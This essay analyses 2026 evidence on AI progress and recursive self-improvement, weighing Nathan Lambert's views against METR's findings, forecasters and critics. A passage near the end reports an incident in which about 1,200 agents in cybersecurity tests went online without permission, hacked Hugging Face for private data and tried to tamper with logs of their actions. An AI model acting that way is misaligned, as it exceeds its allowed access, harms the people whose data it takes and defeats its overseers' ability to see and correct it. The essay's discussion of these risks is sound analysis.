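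Epoch AI found a clearer, earlier change when it compared possible trends on four measures of capability. Three had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the models before them. The fourth measure, from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs haven't recently focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

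METR's researchers hypothesize that loss and capability changed pace at different times because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Benchmarks like those in the ECI let models use many tokens, so a lab can improve its scores by teaching a model to make better use of a long chain of reasoning, even if the base model is hardly better. The hypothesis fits what happened at OpenAI, where reasoning improved first and pretraining later.

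### Have the efficiency gains arrived?

In September, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that nobody had yet seen "the stacking efficiency gains that massively reduce model size and cost". He was describing a fast takeoff, in which each improvement should make the next model so much cheaper to build that progress explodes.

OpenAI's loss record can't settle this because it shows how good the models were on given dates but not how much compute they took to train. Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A lab can reduce loss by training a larger and more expensive model, which is the opposite of what Lambert is asking for.

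METR's assessment of Anthropic challenges his statement more. METR found that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed little of the speedup to faster growth in training compute. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, for a ninefold annual gain in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, progress 1.9 times as fast would mean a 65-fold annual gain. If compute still tripled, efficiency would have to grow about 22-fold a year, and a lab could match its year-old model with less than a twentieth of the compute.

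That would be a massive reduction in cost, but the calculation is fragile. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the efficiency gain is only about sixfold. The calculation also assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of computing. Reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the benchmarks could add points without making models cheaper to train in general. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the index, says that Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain comes from such training.

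Lambert's statement is therefore less secure than it was in September, though it has not been refuted. A lab could help check it by publishing how much computing it now needs to match each of its older models. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs among the biggest unknowns.

### What made progress faster?

Possible causes include more computing power, better data, human ideas and research done with AI. OpenAI's loss record has a good explanation that involves little help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply a backlog of human ideas and use computing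 power that its earlier base models had not used.

The dates support this account of how the break began. Large training runs take months, so OpenAI must have started training its February and March models well before releasing them. Its researchers were still spending close to nothing on coding agents in February. Agents could have contributed much more to the autumn models, but the record doesn't show how much was due to them and how much to further increases in computing.

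Training data may also have contributed. The test consists of code, so a model that trains on more code will probably do better on it, even if it predicts other text no better. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to separate the effects of computing and ideas, because some ideas help mainly in large training runs. If a lab adopts one of these ideas and scales up at the same time, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters little if labs measure progress every few months, because computing grows only modestly in between. It matters a lot in comparisons over several years.

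METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Perhaps Anthropic's doubling came later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

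This is a serious alternative, because nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. Its weak point is that Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, so the large-scale version would need to have come much later. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't, though Anthropic redacted most of it.

Even the shape of Anthropic's curve is open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a one-time jump for the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump might only reflect the models' size, in which case the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate but still substantial.

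Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains what faster progress would imply even if its cause is unknown. For AI to speed up its own development, better models have to provide more research labour, that labour has to add to total research effort, and the effort has to produce better models. If progress is faster and neither staff nor computing has grown faster, at least one of these links must be stronger than he had thought. He raised his estimate most for the first link. The evidence also counts against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears only when progress is several times faster than today.

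That reading is reasonable. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence for a stronger feedback loop, but the 2024 acceleration and the start of OpenAI's break in 2026 are much weaker evidence. A public chart of falling loss or rising scores can't show which improvements came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to report the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would address the question directly.

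### Could this be the steep part of a sigmoid?

A fast year is consistent with Lambert's March essay on Interconnects AI, which predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step" without being the start of a takeoff. But a single sigmoid can't explain a shrinking doubling time. The relative growth rate of the standard curve is k·(1 − y/K), where y is the current level and K is the ceiling, so it is highest at the start and falls as y rises. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last, even in the steep middle, where the curve adds the most per month.

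If time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6 months, something new must have started. It could have been feedback from AI or another sigmoid on top of the old one. *METR Time Horizons* makes a good case for the second explanation. Labs used to use very little of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Going from 1% of the total to 50% is a 50-fold increase, and the share can't grow that much again. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share.

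By November 2026 that slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's doubling time, though it may still come in 2027. OpenAI's pretraining has since started to improve again, which could be the next curve in Lambert's stack. This makes his picture hard to test, because no result could disprove it if every slowdown counts as the top of a sigmoid and every acceleration as the bottom of a new one.

Growth visibly slows before it reaches a ceiling. The table shows how time horizons would change if they followed a single sigmoid from now on, starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months.

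| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Ceiling if the horizon is now 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 months | 2,700 hours |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 270 hours |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 108 hours |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 54 hours |

At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start, a difference about as large as the variation ErnestScribbler found between reasonable methods of analysis. The halfway point would then be less than a year away. By that point the doubling time would have returned to roughly its 2025 value, which METR would almost certainly notice. METR's data would therefore give little warning of a plateau, and the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence against one.

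Acceleration in the time horizon can also be misleading. A model that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon but finite ability. Doubling times might therefore shrink as models approach that point, even if research did not speed up.

A better test would measure how efficiency changes with computing held fixed. Every few months, a lab could use its latest methods to train a model with the same amount of computing, then record the loss and the capability after post-training. If each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last, that would support Lambert's argument that there is a brake on progress. Steady doublings would mean plain exponential growth. If the doublings kept getting shorter for several rounds, while staff and computing for experiments grew no faster than before, that would be hard to explain without a self-amplifying loop. The test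 could also help distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from METR's, because a late start in reinforcement learning should give Anthropic a single increase in pace, while AI-assisted research should keep increasing the pace as the models improve.

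## What do Lambert and his critics now expect?

Lambert's conclusion has changed less since March than his forecasts have. On 19 September 2026 he called his position "a moderate's view" and repeated the three frictions. In the title of his 9 October essay, he predicted rapid progress "but not towards general superintelligence". As late as 2 December, he set aside a segment of *Podcast #21* for "RSI limits" (Lambert, 2026). But in October he also said when he expects machines to take over parts of AI research, and his dates are close to some that his critics give.

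### People still have to understand the results

Lambert still expects human understanding to be the main limit on how fast AI research can go, partly because so much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and setting standards together. He made a related point about benchmarks in *Interconnects* in late October: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

This limit applies only while a lab insists that people understand the work. Agents could build on results that no researcher has understood, and a lab in a race has a reason to let them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who said that once AI could run complete research cycles, humans would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Lambert doesn't explain why labs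 would keep accepting the delay.

He is also wary of forecasts that give one date for an AI "remote worker" or "AI researcher", because these are human jobs and models have a very different mix of strengths from people. He expects models to take over such jobs gradually, with a long tail of tasks that they still can't do.

### What changed in October

Top researchers in industry kept telling Lambert that AI would be better than them at their jobs within a few years. In October he attributed their prediction to the models' rapid gains in engineering, which he doesn't expect to produce a different kind of model.

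He then went further than he had in March and said it was reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two to three years (by late 2028 or 2029). The prediction covers at least architecture and data selection for models of the current class.

He also expects the cost of a given level of model intelligence to fall near-exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently. Much of the work of running a model has clear measures, such as cost per answer, so agents can optimise the whole process. Companies already cut the cost of serving a model by something like 10 to 30% after they announce its price. Lambert expects inference to come close to the chips' maximum computing speed within a few years. Designing chips and models together could then bring further gains of orders of magnitude, but more slowly.

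Lower costs may not relieve the shortage of chips. Lambert expects a Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases demand so much that total consumption rises. Research agents would still compete with paying customers for computing power.

Lambert also thinks it will be easy to improve the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Labs buy many of these from outside companies, and he reports that countless researchers think much of what they buy is "crap", though the labs still profit from it. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, puts the industry at $10 billion and argues that agents are already improving every part of the process. If that is right, AI can help remove the friction caused by poor training tasks, though not the friction caused by slow budget decisions.

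### Does this fit the March essay?

Most of the October essay fits Lambert's earlier view. In March, on Interconnects AI, he already expected models to move from engineering to choosing architectures and settings, so the October essay mainly adds a date. Chip speed also limits how much can be saved by running models more efficiently. If costs fall exponentially for a few years and then level off, that would be one more sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, in his stack.

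But cheaper inference also enlarges an automated research workforce. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a fixed budget could pay for 100 times as many automated researchers after between eight months and just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

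In September, Lambert argued against a fast takeoff partly because nobody had yet seen efficiency gains stack up and make models massively cheaper. In October, he predicted that gains across the whole process of training and running models "will compound". The two views are consistent, because gains that haven't stacked up so far could still do so later. But if his forecast comes true, his September objection would no longer hold, and his case would depend on the claim that cheap automated researchers can improve today's class of models but can't replace it with a better one.

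That claim was already the weakest step in the March essay. The transformer came from architecture research, so if agents can take over that research, Lambert needs to explain why they would keep refining transformers and never find a successor.

### What would change his mind

Lambert says that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would make him see RSI as less predictable and possibly unstable. For now he sees it as closer to a tool that keeps progress going while scaling laws make each step exponentially more expensive. He allows that labs may have seen something frightening that they haven't published, but he thinks it more likely that their staff are reacting to the sight of thousands of agents working fairly productively.

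Lambert doesn't say how anyone would recognise such a breakthrough. The autumn's results in mathematics don't seem to count, since he treats mathematics as an exception. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues offered a more usable test, in which an AI proposes the next post-training paradigm and shows that it works at 30 billion parameters, about the size of Olmo 3.1, from Lambert's former team. This wouldn't require a lab to give its agents billions of dollars' worth of chips.

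### When others expect superhuman AI

Lambert largely agreed with the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but its timelines surprised him. On 11 September, Patel interviewed three researchers from outside the biggest labs. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten. The table is based on a summary of their answers that Lambert had GPT-6 Astra write, and it measures time from the date of the interview.

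| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do broad white-collar remote work over a month | about 1 year, for an "okay" version with uneven abilities | about 3 years for full generality, 80–90% coverage sooner | about 1 year with direct access to workplace software, 2 through a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | about 2 years | finds 2 years plausible | 5–10 years |
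| AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work, including projects lasting years | 3–4 years | about 5 years in areas labs focus on, possibly longer elsewhere | 5–10 years |

O'Neill is cautious for nearly the same reason as Lambert, that researchers have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next, but he still expects superhuman AI within ten years. So someone can accept Lambert's bottleneck and still reject his conclusion, because AI might eventually learn to make those decisions too.

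Patel also asked what technical reason would best explain a 2036 without superintelligence. Millidge suggested that models might master everything people turn into a benchmark and still fail to generalise to real work, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month. Researchers are held back by whatever the model does worst, so writing far more code doesn't make them 100 times as productive. O'Neill said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

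The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its dates later. AXRP's *50*, an interview with scenario co-writer Eli Lifland, gives separate forecasts for three milestones. An *automated coder* takes over coding completely. AGI, as the group defines it, is better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task. *Superintelligence* must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median human.

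Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for AGI, two years later than he had estimated when *AI 2027* came out. He still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's medians were 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. Both probably expect earlier dates now. AXRP released the interview in August 2026, but Lifland recorded it when Claude Opus 4.6 was new, and he said then that recent progress might shorten his timelines.

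Lifland's median estimate for the step from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, but he sees a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. He allows for such a long delay partly because he expects growth in computing and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, so AI that hasn't arrived by then could take much longer. He thinks a fast intelligence explosion would probably come from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. He also thinks nobody has publicly studied how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable. Lambert's forecast depends on that rate of improvement too.

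Lambert's view is close to that of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher he quotes at length. Ngo thinks the people who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years will be "directionally correct" compared with almost everyone else, but "factually wrong". Unless there is a long pause, he expects no superintelligence within eight years, but he expects things to move so fast that it will *feel* as if the short timelines were right.

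Ngo's deadline of eight years from September 2026 falls in 2034, two years before Lifland's median for superintelligence. So Lifland also thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive after that deadline. The two may differ mainly in how likely they think an earlier arrival is, which matters a great deal for deciding how urgently to prepare.

METR's November report on Anthropic came out after Lambert's September and October posts and drew mixed reactions. invertedpassion writes that it spooked many AI insiders. The same post argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already under way and will grow, but that any superintelligence it produces will probably be uneven. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and points to the redactions in METR's report and to Anthropic's approaching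 share sale. The redactions and the sale are good reasons to want the data, but they don't show that the report's estimate is wrong.

### What 25 researchers said

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. The 25 included seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. The sample is small and made up largely of people who already work on the question, so it can show how researchers reason but not how common each view is.

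Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and 15 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have more trouble telling good ones from bad. Many people who worry about recursive self-improvement therefore expect frictions much like those Lambert describes.

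Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Lambert attributes much of the alarm inside the labs to their frenetic, competitive culture. The interviews give this some support, since sceptics pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate to investors. But academics face pressure too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks getting a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Cultural differences may explain why the two groups disagree, but they don't show which group is right.

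In the interviews, a lab researcher guessed that models needed about five more doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon, at one doubling every four months, which would take until about May 2027. By November 2026, METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, and at its latest doubling time, models would reach 40 hours about two months later. Progress on this measure has been ahead of the researcher's forecast, although METR has changed its tasks since the forecast.

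Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Internal use would make Lambert's forecast harder to check, because outsiders would see the effects of a stronger self-improvement loop only after a delay.

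### The case for preparing now

Chan and colleagues made the strongest opposing statement in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Most of the authors work outside AI companies, so lab culture can't explain much of their concern.

Lambert's critics accept nearly all the frictions he describes but disagree with him about how large they are. Their list includes duplicated effort, scarce computing power, long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate, but not company politics. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI takes over, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best.

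They extend METR's trend to tentatively predict that AI will automate months-long research projects in mid-2028. The newer measurements fit that date, since a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by June 2028. But the trend leaves out most of the harder-to-measure work that Lambert considers decisive.

The group also discusses training data, which is not among Lambert's three frictions. It cites a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models avoid this limit by learning from their own attempts, which a computer checks. The group thinks AI research allows something similar, because agents can make a change and see whether it speeds up their progress. In biology, they would have to wait for slower, more expensive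 experiments.

The group's answer on tasks that resist automation is weaker. It relies on a mathematical model in which an explosion can happen despite such tasks if AI takes over both software and hardware research fast enough. The group admits that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow everything else. It has shown that an explosion is possible in theory despite Lambert's first friction, but not that one is likely.

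The group claims only that the evidence is consistent with an explosion. It says AI's contribution has not reached the level needed to start one but is probably getting close. Its case for acting now depends more on the stakes and timing than on this evidence, since governments could not write laws fast enough once an explosion had begun. Someone who thinks Lambert is probably right could still accept that argument.

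Its first priority is to get governments better information. They would consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and research agents. Independent auditors might work inside some companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. These measures would be useful whichever forecast is right, because they would provide data that both sides lack. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favored more transparency, but they were split on fixed "red lines" for AI development.

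The group wants governments to consider limits on automated research. It also proposes tools for verifying international agreements and isolated networks for testing research agents. It suggests that rival countries share reports of incidents and use war games to rehearse for an intelligence explosion. To help society adapt, it recommends emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks, and safeguards against governments using AI to escape legal limits.

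### Does slower progress mean less danger?

The argument about risk became national news in September, when the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of human extinction above 10%. On Interconnects, Lambert replied that complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing. But he takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological attacks. He thinks the biggest short-term risk could be that labs haven't secured their own systems and don't watch their models closely enough.

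Lambert argues that nobody has proved that RSI causes the risks its believers predict. But a lack of proof doesn't make those risks very unlikely. Even if the frictions he describes slow AI's improvement, people might not be able to control an AI that eventually became far more capable.

Both sides cite what appears to be the incident Noam Brown described, in which OpenAI agents taking separate cybersecurity tests began to coordinate. According to Chan and colleagues, the roughly 1,200 agents got onto the internet without permission, hacked Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

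Lambert reads this as agents using skills nobody knew they had in order to finish their assigned task. He calls it "a huge win" because, loosely speaking, the models were doing what people had told them to. He is much more critical of OpenAI, which took weeks to learn of some of the hacks. He doubts that financial pressure will let labs stay cautious for long.

A reader on Interconnects answered that the incident already shows a substantial risk of losing control, at current capabilities and without RSI. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that the reader quoted, the agents knew hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some expressed ethical hesitation, but they rarely stopped. The reader added that obedience isn't enough for safety, since someone will eventually give a powerful system careless or malicious instructions. This is a good reply, because it means Lambert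 could be right about takeoff and still underestimate the danger.

Faster progress would worsen the problem Lambert describes. If progress were ten times as fast as now, a lab that took three weeks to notice its agents misbehaving would notice only after the equivalent of about seven months of progress at today's pace. People would have less time to correct mistakes, and they might lose the expertise to spot them as they did less of the research themselves. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine.

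They also give reasons why the danger might be smaller. AI could speed up safety research, and cybersecurity defences might improve as fast as attacks. Models could also become superhuman in a few fields long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This last possibility is close to what Lambert expects.

The two sides disagree more sharply about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lambert supports them partly because organisations can use them to find and fix their own security holes. The reader replied that people would run an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra with essentially no containment, and that defenders have to close every hole because attackers need only one.

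In autumn Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model he considers about as capable at hacking, had been available for over a month without causing a disaster. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word, and he said he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. By mid-November he thought a major hack with a popular Chinese open model was a matter of "when, not if".
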